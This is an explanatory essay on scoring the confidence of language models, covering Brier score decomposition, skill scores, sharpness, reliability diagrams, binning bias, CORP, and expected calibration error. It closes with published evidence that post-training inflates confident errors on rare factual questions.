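In the example, accuracy equals confidence in all three groups, so the reliability error is 0. Resolution is 0.5 × (0.2 − 0.41)² + 0.3 × (0.5 − 0.41)² + 0.2 × (0.8 − 0.41)², or 0.0549. Uncertainty is 0.41 × 0.59, or 0.2419. The Brier score is therefore 0 − 0.0549 + 0.2419 = 0.1870, which matches the direct calculation.

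**Uncertainty** is the Brier score you would get by giving every answer the same confidence, equal to the model's overall accuracy. **Resolution** is how much that score improves if each answer is instead given the actual accuracy of answers at its confidence level. **Reliability error** is how much the score then worsens if the model's own confidences are used in place of those accuracies. (Meteorologists usually call this term "reliability", which is confusing because a higher value is worse.) Resolution can't exceed uncertainty, and equals it only if the answers at each confidence level are all right or all wrong.

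Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, proved that every strictly proper score, not only the squared-error Brier score, splits into the same three kinds of term. Siegert points out that the Brier score is special because its terms are also squared distances on a reliability diagram, so people can see them in a plot.

### Three ways for confidence to rise

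Now suppose developers post-train the model and its average confidence rises. Here are three things that might have happened:

- **Case A.** The model gives the same 1,000 answers but attaches 0.95 to all of them.
- **Case B.** The model gives the same answers in the same three groups, but the confidences have gone up from 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 to 0.70, 0.85 and 0.97.
- **Case C.** The model now gets 610 answers right. It attaches 0.95 to 600 answers, of which 570 are right, and 0.10 to the other 400, of which 40 are right.

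| | Base model | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 410 | 410 | 410 | 610 |
| Mean confidence | 0.41 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Reliability error | 0 | 0.2916 | 0.1675 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0.0549 | 0 | 0.0549 | 0.1734 |
| Uncertainty | 0.2419 | 0.2419 | 0.2419 | 0.2379 |
| Brier score | 0.1870 | 0.5335 | 0.3545 | 0.0645 |

Cases A and B are both confidence collapse, but the damage in case B is reversible. Anyone who has graded a sample of the model's answers can make a lookup table that converts 0.70 back to 0.2, 0.85 to 0.5 and 0.97 to 0.8. This returns the Brier score to 0.1870, the base model's score. Users without the table see 70% confidence on answers that are usually wrong.

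Recalibration helps case A much less, because case A has only one confidence level and recalibration can only change every 0.95 to 0.41. This lowers the score from 0.5335 to 0.2419, which is still 0.0549 worse than the base model's. That difference is the base model's resolution, which recalibration cannot recover when every answer has the same confidence.

Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026) give a general proof in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* that recalibration can reduce only the reliability error. In their example, half of the cases have a 90% chance of a positive outcome and the other half have a 10% chance, but a classifier gives all of them 0.5. The classifier is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.16 higher than if it gave each half its true probability. Removing that difference requires a different confidence score that retains more information from the input.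 For a language model, case A therefore shows that one confidence measure has lost information, which another measure, such as agreement among samples, might still contain.

Case C is a competence gain. The model is more often right, its confidences match its accuracy, and its resolution has more than tripled.

These cases are hard to tell apart with simpler statistics. Mean confidence rises in all three. The number of confident errors, at the usual threshold of 0.95, rises from 0 in the base model to 590 in case A, 40 in case B and 30 in case C. By that count, case B, where confidence is badly inflated, looks almost the same as case C, where the model has improved. Dividing by the number of confident answers helps, since 20% of them are wrong in case B and 5% in case C, the error rate expected at a confidence of 0.95.

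### Skill scores

A Brier score of 0.187 doesn't mean much by itself, so forecasters often turn it into a skill score, which compares it with the score of some simple reference forecast:

skill = 1 − *B*/*B*ᵣₑ𝒻

Perfect forecasts have a skill of 1, and forecasts that only match the reference have a skill of 0. If the reference is the base rate, *B*ᵣₑ𝒻 is the uncertainty term, and skill equals (resolution − reliability error)/uncertainty. Skill is 0.23 for the base model, −1.21 for case A, −0.47 for case B and 0.73 for case C. So in case B, a user who treated the confidences as probabilities would do worse than one who ignored them and assumed a 41% chance every time, even though the confidences contain as much information as the base model's.

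A small share of false certainties can make skill negative. Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, describes a hypothetical forecaster with six equally common forecast values. Five, ranging from 5% to 45%, match the true probabilities exactly. The sixth is 100%, for events that happen 55% of the time. Resolution is 0.0292, but the sixth value alone produces a reliability error of 0.0338, so the forecaster does worse than someone who always gives the base rate.

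The choice of reference matters because confidences assigned without looking at the questions can get different Brier scores. For a model that is right 41% of the time, always giving 0.41 scores 0.2419, always giving 0.5 scores 0.25, and picking a random number between 0 and 1 scores 0.333 on average. None of these methods distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Jolliffe and Stephenson would say the Brier score isn't equitable, since an equitable score would give all three the same average. They proved that no proper score can be equitable if it is an average of separate scores for each forecast, so there is no absolute zero for skill. One of their suggestions is to drop the word "skill" and compare the scores of different systems.

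Siegert argues that the base rate is often too easy a reference, and that the reference should be whatever people would use without the forecast. For forecasts of average European summer temperature, he replaced the long-run climate with a prediction based on the previous year. Under a score similar to the Brier score but suited to temperatures, resolution fell from 0.079 to 0.043 degrees, while the reliability term stayed the same. Resolution fell because part of the forecasts' apparent value had come from a warming trend that anyone could have used.

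For a language model, a tougher reference might be its accuracy on each type of question, such as questions about birthplaces or film directors. This guards against the pooling error, as analysing strata separately does.

Jolliffe and Stephenson note that the skill score is no longer strictly proper when the base rate comes from the same answers that are being scored, because the reference then depends on the outcomes. The problem shrinks as the sample grows. Developers should still use the Brier score to train or select models, and keep the skill score for describing the results.

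### Sharpness is not resolution

Sharpness is how close a model's confidences are to 0 or 1. The Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research describes it as a tendency to predict extreme values. Sharpness can be measured from the confidences alone, but measuring resolution also requires graded answers because it depends on the outcomes too.

A natural way to measure sharpness is to average *p*(1 − *p*) over the answers. This is 0.25 if every confidence is 0.5 and 0 if every confidence is 0 or 1, so lower means sharper. Another common choice is the variance of the confidences, which is higher when they are more spread out. On case A, the two give opposite results:

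| | Mean *p*(1 − *p*) | Variance of confidences | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.1870 | 0.0549 | 0.0549 |
| Case A | 0.0475 | 0 | 0 |
| Case B | 0.1491 | 0.0115 | 0.0549 |
| Case C | 0.0645 | 0.1734 | 0.1734 |

Case A is the sharpest of the four by mean *p*(1 − *p*), because 0.95 is close to 1, but it isn't sharp at all by variance, because every answer has the same confidence. For any set of confidences with mean *m*, the two measures add up to *m*(1 − *m*). If the mean is fixed, a lower mean *p*(1 − *p*) always comes with a higher variance, so both measures rank the same model as sharper. Their rankings can differ only when the mean changes, and post-training often changes it a lot.

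Definitions of sharpness reflect both ideas. In the Developmental Testbed Center's *Attributes of Forecast Quality*, forecasts have low sharpness if they stay near a constant, climate-like value. This definition is closer to the variance. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification* (Hebling Vieira, 2026) calls the variance "refinement", which avoids confusion between the two meanings of sharpness.

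The word "sharpness" has also been used for other quantities. Hebling Vieira traces the first split of the Brier score to Sanders in 1963, who had two terms, reliability and "sharpness". Sanders's sharpness is the average variance of the outcomes within each confidence level. This equals uncertainty minus resolution, which is the Brier score after recalibration. In case A it is 0.2419, while mean *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.0475. Bröcker mentions that some people call the resolution term the sharpness term. Readers should therefore check which formula was used before drawing conclusions from a claim that a model has become "sharper".

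Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, recommend maximising sharpness subject to calibration. They studied forecasts of quantities such as wind speed, and supported the recommendation with a simulation of four forecasters who each made 10,000 forecasts. One forecaster knew everything that could be known in advance, one always issued the long-run distribution, and the other two had deliberate flaws. All four passed the standard calibration check, so sharpness was needed to identify the best one. The best forecaster's ranges meant to contain the outcome 90% of the time were 3.29 units wide on average, compared with 4.65 for the one who always issued the long-run distribution.

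Models have to be calibrated before we rank them by sharpness. Ranking the four language models by mean *p*(1 − *p*) alone would put case A, which has the worst Brier score, ahead of case C, which has the best. Only the base model and case C are calibrated, and case C is the sharper of the two. If cases A and B are recalibrated first, case C still ranks first, the base model and case B tie for second, and case A comes last.

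Gneiting and colleagues conjectured that maximising sharpness subject to calibration always leads to the ideal forecast, and they found that some weaker kinds of calibration aren't strict enough. For right-or-wrong answers, if a model is calibrated, the variance of its confidences equals its resolution and mean *p*(1 − *p*) equals its Brier score, as the rows for the base model and case C show. Making a calibrated model sharper, by that measure, is therefore the same as lowering its Brier score. Bröcker proved that the recalibrated version of a forecast has the best expected score of any forecast derived from the original, and offers this as an answer to the conjecture.

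A quick check for overconfidence is to compare a model's Brier score with its mean *p*(1 − *p*), which is the score it would be expected to get if its confidences were accurate. In case A the expected score is 0.0475 and the actual score is 0.5335. A large gap like this proves miscalibration, but a miscalibrated model can also have no gap. If a model puts 0.5 on everything, its Brier score and its mean *p*(1 − *p*) are both 0.25, however often it is right.

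### When the two models have different accuracy

Cases A and B were easy to compare with the base model because the answers were the same. Real post-training changes the answers, which also changes the uncertainty term.

On rare questions, the uncertainty term can make an improvement look like a decline. Suppose a model gets 10% of a set right and gives every answer a confidence of 0.1. Its Brier score is 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09. After post-training it gets 30% right and gives every answer 0.3, for a score of 0.21. Three times as many answers are correct and the confidence is still perfectly calibrated, but the Brier score has more than doubled. Reliability error and resolution are zero before and after post-training, so the whole change is in uncertainty, which rises because it's harder to predict which answers are right when 30% are than when 10% are.

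The Brier score measures the quality of the model's confidences and doesn't directly reward correct answers. On familiar questions, though, higher accuracy usually lowers the uncertainty term, which can improve the score. Going from 50% right to 90% right, for example, lowers uncertainty from 0.25 to 0.09. A developer who sees the Brier score improve on such questions therefore can't assume that the model has become better at recognising its mistakes.

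Skill scores don't make models with different accuracy fully comparable. Suppose one model is right half the time and has a Brier score of 0.15, which is a skill of 0.40. Another is right 90% of the time and has a Brier score of 0.08, which is a skill of 0.11. The second is a better source of answers and has the lower Brier score, but its confidence gives a user less information beyond its overall accuracy. Researchers therefore need to report accuracy alongside all three terms. They can also repeat the comparison using only the questions where both models gave the same answer. This makes uncertainty equal, but it leaves out the questions that post-training affected most.

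### Grouping the confidences

Murphy's formulas assume that a model uses a limited number of confidence values, each many times. Percentages that a model writes roughly fit this assumption. Token probabilities rarely repeat exactly, so researchers sort them into bins, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, and use the average confidence in each bin, which loses any differences within a bin.

*Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, by Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe, shows that when forecasts are grouped into bins, the three terms no longer add up to the Brier score. The full formula also needs the variance of the forecasts within each bin and the covariance between forecasts and outcomes within each bin. In a test on 4,928 forecasts of whether parts of the Pacific would be warmer than normal, the true Brier score was 0.19, but with few bins the three-term sum was up to 25% too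 high, mainly because wide bins understated the resolution.

For post-trained models, this can lead to the wrong diagnosis. Suppose the three groups in case B had ended up at 0.91, 0.95 and 0.99. The ordering is intact, and recalibration could still recover all the information in the base model's confidence. But with ten bins of equal width, all 1,000 answers land in the top one. The calculation gives a resolution of 0, although the true value is still 0.0549, and the researcher wrongly concludes that the information is gone, as it is in case A.

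Bins with equal numbers of answers avoid this problem because they are narrow where the confidences crowd together. Stephenson and colleagues suggest adding the two extra terms to resolution, which makes it less sensitive to bin width. In the squeezed version of case B, with only one occupied bin, their generalised resolution would be 0.0137. This is a sign of some resolution, but it is far below the true figure.

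Siegert's score differences always add up without extra terms, because *B*(*p*) is calculated from the original confidences. They also work with other ways of recalibrating, such as fitting a smooth curve, but the result depends on the method. In a set of 27 yes-or-no temperature forecasts, Siegert found a reliability term of 0.022 with five bins and 0.010 with a fitted logistic curve. Neither value is wrong, but with so few forecasts, the five bins may have fitted chance patterns in the sample that the smoother curve did not.

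The squared difference between mean confidence and the base rate, which Hebling Vieira calls calibration in the large, is useful and needs no bins. In case B it is (0.799 − 0.41)², or 0.151, so nine tenths of the reliability error is a general upward shift in confidence. But errors in opposite directions can cancel out. For example, the figure is zero for a model that is 0.9 confident on answers that are right 70% of the time and 0.3 confident on an equal number that are right 50% of the time.

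### Small samples

Narrower bins cause the opposite problem. If every answer has its own bin, the accuracy in each bin is either 0 or 1, so recalibration looks perfect and resolution equals uncertainty. Even a model like the one in case A would appear to have perfect resolution if its confidences varied by meaningless amounts around 0.95. *B*(*q*) is generally too optimistic because we use the same answers to recalibrate the confidences and to score them. For this reason, *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* (2011) warns that the decomposition overstates what recalibration could achieve.

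The effect can be large in a small stratum. Suppose a model is right 41% of the time and its confidence is unrelated to whether it's right. A researcher grades 50 answers, five at each of ten confidence levels. By chance, some levels will have four right and others none. The calculated resolution will average about 0.044 when the true value is 0. That is about 80% of the base model's genuine resolution of 0.0549. With 1,000 answers at the same ten levels, the average would be about 0.002.

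Ferro and Fricker (2012), in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*, showed that the standard formulas overestimate the reliability error and underestimate uncertainty, while the error in resolution can go either way. The reliability error comes out too high because a squared gap can't be negative. Even if a model is perfectly calibrated, the observed accuracy in a group will usually differ slightly from the true accuracy, and every difference adds to the total.

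Their correction estimates the size of the chance gaps and removes them. For the reliability error, it subtracts *a*ₖ(1 − *a*ₖ)/(*n*ₖ − 1) from each group's squared gap before averaging. For a group of ten answers with five right, that is 0.25/9, or about 0.028. The correction makes the same deduction from resolution, then adds uncertainty/(*N* − 1). It multiplies uncertainty by *N*/(*N* − 1). A corrected term can be slightly negative, which means that the data show no sign of a real effect.

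Ferro and Fricker also proved that no version of the decomposition can be completely free of bias, because a group may contain only one answer. An estimate based on one answer can take only two values, one if the answer is right and another if it's wrong, so its average over many repetitions is a straight-line function of the true accuracy. The reliability error contains the accuracy squared, so no such estimate can match it on average at every accuracy. Two answers are enough to estimate a square without bias, which is why the correction includes *n*ₖ − 1 and skips groups of one. Researchers don't control how many answers fall at each confidence level, so there is always some chance of a group with only one. In a large test with few groups, this chance is too small to matter.

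Bias in these estimates is often smaller than their random variation from test to test. Siegert simulated 100 tests of his six-value forecaster, with 250 forecasts in each. The standard formula overestimated the reliability error by 0.0032 on average, and the corrected one underestimated it by 0.0012, about what chance would produce in 100 tests. But a single test's result typically differed from the average by about 0.012, with or without the correction. For resolution, whose true value was 0.0292, the typical difference was about 0.008. Two tests of the same forecaster could easily differ by 0.01, so a difference of that size between a base model and its post-trained version, measured on a few hundred rare questions, may be due to chance.

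## Drawing and reading a reliability diagram

A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence, which shows where on the confidence scale a model is miscalibrated. For example, a model might be calibrated at 0.3 and badly overconfident at 0.9. Reliability error and resolution don't show this because they are averages over a whole set of answers.

### Building the diagram

Laurence Wilson's *Verification of probability and ensemble forecasts*, a set of teaching slides from Environment Canada, gives the standard method. Suppose researchers have graded a model's answers to 400 questions about obscure subjects. They sort the answers by confidence, divide them into groups, usually called bins, and calculate each group's mean confidence and accuracy.

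| Confidence range | Answers | Mean confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Distance to diagonal | Distance to base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 50 | 0.10 | 5 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 50 | 0.30 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 50 | 0.50 | 15 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 50 | 0.70 | 20 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 200 | 0.95 | 110 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.15 |

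Each row becomes a point, with mean confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. Some people plot the middle of the row's confidence range instead of the mean. In the last row, that would move the point from 0.95 to 0.90 and make the model look less overconfident than it is.

The diagonal reference line marks where accuracy equals confidence. A horizontal line marks the base rate, 160 out of 400, or 0.40. Wilson adds a "no-skill" line halfway between the two. A histogram underneath shows how many answers are in each group.

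The reliability error is the average squared vertical distance of the points from the diagonal, and the resolution is their average squared vertical distance from the base-rate line. Both averages give larger groups more weight. Here the reliability error is 0.0975 and the resolution is 0.0288. A group raises the skill score if its point is closer to the diagonal than to the base-rate line. Only the two lowest groups raise it, and the overall skill is −0.29, which is worse than always assuming the base rate.

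### What the shapes mean

Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. In the example, the curve starts on the diagonal and drops further below it as confidence rises. The Met Office's *Reliability and sharpness diagrams* describes a similar pattern in an illustrative set of seasonal forecasts, where an event forecast with 65% probability happened about 55% of the time. The Met Office suggests using the diagram to make rough corrections, such as treating 65% as 55%.

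A flat curve is worse because it means the model has no resolution. If accuracy is 0.40 at every confidence level, an answer given with 0.9 confidence is no more likely to be right than one given with 0.3, and rescaling the confidence scores can't change that.

Sometimes a model gives nearly every answer with near-certainty, so almost all the data fall in one point close to 1 and there is hardly a curve. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models to state their confidence on tests of general knowledge, maths and common misconceptions. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave exactly 100 on 68.4% of the questions and was right on 79% of those. *Grounded or Guessing?* (2026) includes a more extreme case. On a test that asks vision-language models whether an object is in a picture, P(True) put almost every answer in a single high-confidence group, while accuracy was around 0.5.

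Without the histogram, it is easy to miss that a single point represents most of the answers. Suppose a model gives 960 of 1,000 answers a confidence of 0.98 and gets half of those 960 right. It gives ten answers each at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and gets two, four, six and eight right. The diagram then has four points exactly on the diagonal and one far below it, so the model looks well calibrated almost everywhere. The histogram shows that the four points on the diagonal represent only 4% of the answers. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) uses a logarithmic scale for the counts, which keeps the small groups visible next to the large one.

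*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* overlays two histograms of the model's confidence, one for right answers and one for wrong. Both peak near 1 in confidence collapse, but they peak at different values if the model separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

The histogram also helps when the curve looks good. *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2021) compared rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger. Two of the methods had curves fairly close to the diagonal and nearly the same reliability error, 0.018 and 0.017, but their resolutions were 0.030 and 0.056. After recalibration, the forecasts from the method with higher resolution were more spread out.

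*Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) recommends adding a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve to the reliability diagram. For a language model, this curve plots the share of right answers with confidence above a threshold against the share of wrong answers above it, for every possible threshold. The ROC curve depends only on the order of the confidences. If post-training inflates every confidence but keeps the order and the answers the same, the reliability curve drops while the ROC curve stays the same.

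### Brier's 85 rain forecasts

Brier's comparison of 85 forecasts with the weather that followed is an early example of the numbers behind such a diagram:

| Forecast probability of rain | Share of cases with rain |
|---|---|
| 0.00–0.19 | 0.07 |
| 0.20–0.39 | 0.10 |
| 0.40–0.59 | 0.29 |
| 0.60–0.79 | 0.40 |
| 0.80–1.00 | 0.50 |

If we plot each share at the middle of its range, every point is below the diagonal, and the gap grows from about 0.03 to 0.40. Rain followed only half of the forecasts of 80 to 100%. But the curve rises throughout, so the forecasts separated wetter occasions from drier ones.

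Brier wrote that readers also need to know how often the forecaster used each range, but his table doesn't include those numbers. Suppose the top range contained 16 forecasts and rain followed eight. If the true chance of rain had been 90% each time, a result that low would happen less than once in 10,000 tries. If the range contained only two forecasts and rain followed one, the same 90% chance would give a result that low 19% of the time.

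### Why diagrams for rare questions are unstable

The same problem affects any stratum with few questions. The standard error of an observed accuracy is roughly how far it typically falls from the true accuracy. For *n* answers with a true accuracy of *a*, it is √(*a*(1 − *a*)/*n*). At a true accuracy of 0.95, the standard error is about 0.049 with 20 answers and about 0.010 with 500. Even if the model's confidence of 0.95 is exactly right, a point based on 20 answers will land at 0.85 or lower about one time in 13.

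Pooling the strata gives each point more answers, but it can hide miscalibration within individual strata. In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, the pooled diagram was close to the diagonal, but the separate diagrams showed underconfidence of 0.05 in the category labelled 3 to 5 choices and overconfidence of 0.22 in the one labelled 11 or more. It's better to draw one diagram per stratum and use fewer, wider groups where answers are scarce. Wilson notes that the groups don't all need the same width.

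The choice of groups can still change how the diagram looks. Dimitriadis and colleagues plotted the same Niamey forecasts with 9, 10 and 11 equal-width groups, and the three diagrams looked drastically different. Groups with equal numbers of answers can be unstable too, because many identical confidences may fall on a boundary. This is likely with stated confidence. GPT-5.2, for example, stated a confidence of exactly 95 on 42.1% of the questions in Dai and Wang's tests.

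### Consistency bands

Bröcker and Smith (2006), in *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams*, introduced a way to show how far a point could fall from the diagonal by chance. Their method keeps the model's confidences but replaces the real grades with ones simulated as if the model were calibrated, so an answer at 0.95 has a 95% chance of being marked right. It then recalculates each group's accuracy and repeats the process many times. The middle 90% of a group's simulated accuracies form its 90% consistency band.

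For 20 answers at 0.95 confidence, the 90% band runs from 0.85 to 1. For 500 answers, it runs from about 0.93 to 0.97. An observed accuracy of 0.90 is therefore unremarkable with 20 answers but strong evidence of overconfidence with 500. A point inside the band doesn't prove that the model is calibrated, because a very overconfident model can still produce a point inside a wide band. In a diagram with ten points, about one may fall outside its band by chance.

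Some diagrams have confidence bands instead. These surround the observed curve and show which true accuracies are plausible given the data.

Dimitriadis and colleagues warn that both kinds of band usually assume independent cases. Ten questions about the same obscure footballer aren't independent, since a model that confuses him with someone else may get all ten wrong. Bands computed as if they were independent will be too narrow.

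### Letting the data choose the groups

Dimitriadis and colleagues' method, CORP, removes the need to choose groups by hand. It uses isotonic regression, which assumes that accuracy never falls as confidence rises and finds the curve that best fits the grades under that assumption. The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm computes this curve, and it's simple enough to work through on paper for six answers.

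The procedure starts with the answers in order of increasing confidence, each given a value of 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. Wherever one value is higher than the next, the procedure merges the two and replaces them with the average across all the answers they cover. It continues until no value is higher than the next.

| Confidence | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
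| Grade | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Merge 0.45 and 0.60 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Merge 0.85 and 0.95 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Merge 0.75 with that pair | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Merging the last two answers creates a new violation, because the answer at 0.75 still has a value of 1 and the merged pair now has 0.5. The final merge removes this violation. The last row gives the recalibrated confidences. Each run of equal values forms a flat segment in the diagram and serves as one group.

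Recalibration lowers the Brier score from 0.290 to 0.194, so the reliability error is 0.096. Always giving the base rate of 0.5 would score 0.250, so the resolution is 0.056. Six answers are too few to support any conclusion, but the procedure is the same for 6,000.

Long flat segments show where a forecast has no resolution. For example, CORP assigned a recalibrated probability of 0.481 to all of a leading European system's forecasts for Niamey between 21/52 and 42/52. The event was therefore about equally likely whether the system forecast 40% or 81%.

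The assumption that accuracy never falls as confidence rises is often reasonable, because many dips in a reliability curve are noise from small groups. In Dimitriadis and colleagues' simulations, CORP came closer to the true curve than the usual methods in almost every setting. The exception was a nearly flat true curve, where using very few groups worked slightly better. This exception matters here because confidence collapse can produce a nearly flat curve.

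CORP can also hide a real drop in accuracy. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 answers right at 0.80 confidence but only 50 of 100 right at 0.97. This could happen if the second group contains many rare names, since the geometric mean can inflate confidence in names with several tokens. A gap this large would rarely arise by chance. CORP merges the groups and assigns 0.60 to both, so the model's confidence appears uninformative even though its most confident answers most need checking. Plotting the ordinary group accuracies next to the CORP curve would reveal the drop.

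### Expected calibration error

Many papers reduce the diagram to a single number, the expected calibration error (ECE). It is the average distance between the points and the diagonal, with larger groups given more weight:

ECE = Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*) × |*a*ₖ − *P*ₖ|

The symbols mean the same as in the formula for reliability error, which differs only in squaring the distances. For the 400 answers above, the ECE is 0.275.

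One fault of ECE is that it depends on how the answers are grouped by confidence. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 0.81 confidence and gets 88 right, and gives another 100 at 0.99 and gets 92 right. With groups 0.2 wide, all 200 answers are in the same group. Mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.90, so the ECE is 0. With groups 0.1 wide, the two sets are in separate groups. Confidence and accuracy differ by 0.07 in each, so the ECE is 0.07.

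Dai and Wang found differences of this kind in real data when they grouped the same answers and confidences in two ways. On MMLU, GPT-5.2 had an ECE of 0.082 with ten groups of equal width and 0.051 with ten groups of equal size. For Llama 4 Maverick, the figures were 0.115 and 0.078.

The number of groups sometimes hardly affects the ECE. When *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) used between 10 and 25 groups to test Llama 3 in languages other than English, the ECE stayed between 22.83% and 23.27%. This may be because the model was overconfident at nearly every confidence level. If mean confidence exceeds accuracy in every group, the ECE equals overall mean confidence minus overall accuracy, however the researcher divides the answers.

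Computing the ECE without groups doesn't solve the problem. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) shows that this ungrouped ECE can jump after a tiny change in the predictions. Suppose a model always gets one question right and another wrong. If its confidence is 0.5 on both, the ECE is 0. If its confidence is 0.501 on the first and 0.499 on the second, the ECE is 0.499, because each confidence is now compared with the result of a single question. The ECE rises even though the confidences have become slightly more informative.

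ECE also ignores resolution, so a model that always states its base rate gets a perfect score of 0. Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *The ACUTE Protocol*, illustrate this with four ways of assigning confidence to answers that are right half the time. Adding the Brier scores shows how differently the two measures rank them:

| Confidence assigned | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to right answers, 0 to wrong ones | 0 | 0 |
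| 0.75 to right answers, 0.25 to wrong ones | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| 0.5 to every answer | 0 | 0.25 |
| A random number from 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.271 |

The choice of 0.75 and 0.25 has the worst ECE, worse even than random numbers, although it separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly.

Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, prove that replacing every confidence with the average confidence never makes the ECE worse, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. A developer who selects models by ECE may therefore favour one whose confidence never varies. The paper's alternative measure divides the answers in two at a random confidence level, squares the total error in each part, and averages over all possible dividing points. Hartline and colleagues prove that honest reporting gets the best expected result under this measure.

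*Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) points out that a method that is highly confident in everything can have a deceptively low ECE where accuracy is high. A model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.95 has an ECE of 0 on familiar questions that it gets right 95% of the time, and 0.65 on obscure ones that it gets right 30% of the time.

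On hard questions, ECE can reveal miscalibration that the Brier score hides. In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Llama 3's Chinese results had the worst ECE of any language (41.94%) but nearly the best Brier score among the non-English languages (19.56%). Most of the answers were wrong, so the uncertainty term was small and the Brier score looked good despite the overconfidence. The same can happen in a stratum of very rare questions.

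## What post-training has been found to do to confidence on rare questions

The most direct evidence about obscure facts comes from Huang and colleagues, who asked five open models the same 22,267 questions. Each model had 7 to 15 billion parameters and was tested in a base and a post-trained version. PopQA supplied 12,509 of the questions, and the rest came from TriviaQA, which was written by quiz enthusiasts and leans towards better-known subjects. The models picked their most probable token at every step. Huang and colleagues measured confidence as the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, which isn't a true probability of being correct.

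In this table, each cell gives the base model's figure and then the post-trained model's. The percentages follow from the published counts.

| Model | Confident errors | Accuracy of answers at 0.95 or above | Share of answers at 0.95 or above | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97, then 1,366 | 96.1%, then 75.2% | 11%, then 25% | 0.097, then 0.378 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50, then 1,768 | 97.4%, then 74.4% | 9%, then 31% | 0.042, then 0.400 |
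| Llama 3.1 8B | 38, then 596 | 97.4%, then 89.3% | 6%, then 25% | 0.018, then 0.262 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 56, then 560 | 96.8%, then 89.5% | 8%, then 24% | 0.017, then 0.264 |
| Qwen3-14B | 104, then 2,061 | 96.3%, then 76.5% | 13%, then 40% | 0.066, then 0.371 |

When a base model was at least 0.95 confident, it was almost always right. After post-training, about one confident answer in four was wrong for Mistral-7B and the two Qwen models, and about one in ten for Llama and Mistral Nemo. A calibrated model would get at most one in twenty of its confident answers wrong.

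Confident errors rose 10- to 35-fold after post-training, partly because the models answered confidently more often, whether they were right or wrong. Qwen3-8B's confident errors rose 35-fold, but the share of its confident answers that were wrong rose about tenfold, from 2.6% to 25.6%. The larger Qwen3-14B didn't avoid this rise, and it made more confident errors than Qwen3-8B both before and after post-training.

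The ECE figures prove that reliability error rose after post-training in all five model pairs. Reliability error can't exceed the ECE, because the gap between confidence and accuracy is never more than 1 and squaring it can't make it larger. It also can't be less than the square of the ECE. Mistral-7B's reliability error, for example, was at most 0.097 before post-training and at least 0.143 after it. Only 42% of the post-trained Mistral's answers were right. If it was overconfident at every confidence level, which is roughly how Huang and colleagues describe its reliability diagram, its mean confidence was about 0.79.

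### Did the confidence lose information?

A lookup table can undo reliability error, but it can't restore lost resolution. The published counts only allow a crude estimate of resolution, because they sort the answers into just two groups, above and below 0.95. With two groups, resolution is *w*(1 − *w*) × (*a*₁ − *a*₂)², where *w* is the share of answers in the upper group and *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the accuracies of the two groups. For Mistral-7B this gives

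before post-training: 0.111 × 0.889 × (0.961 − 0.468)² = 0.024

after post-training: 0.247 × 0.753 × (0.752 − 0.306)² = 0.037.

Resolution rose by half, even though the model's confident answers had become much less trustworthy. In the other four pairs, resolution more than doubled.

I would be a mistake to read this as a competence gain.

The base model put nearly nine tenths of its answers below 0.95, and this split treats a confidence of 0.2 the same as 0.9. The invented base model from the Brier score example, which used only the confidence levels 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, had a resolution of 0.0549, but splitting its answers at 0.95 would give a resolution of 0. Post-training moves more answers past the threshold, which makes it a better place to divide them. Counts above and below 0.95 therefore can't show whether information was lost, which would require the confidence and grade of every answer.

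The paper's own breakdown by question set also gives a different result, although it supposedly covers the same pair of models and the same questions. In the breakdown, the share of Mistral-7B's answers with confidence of 0.95 or above rises from 27% to 48% after post-training, the accuracy of those answers falls from 98.9% to 84.6%, and the resolution of the split falls from 0.145 to 0.124. Overall accuracy rises after post-training in this table but falls in the other, so the two tables conflict on both accuracy and resolution.

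At least one of the Brier scores in the breakdown can't be right. The breakdown gives the base Mistral a score of 0.182 on PopQA, but with the listed counts and an ECE of 0.045, the score could be at most about 0.143. The rise in confident errors and in ECE still holds, as it appears in both tables.

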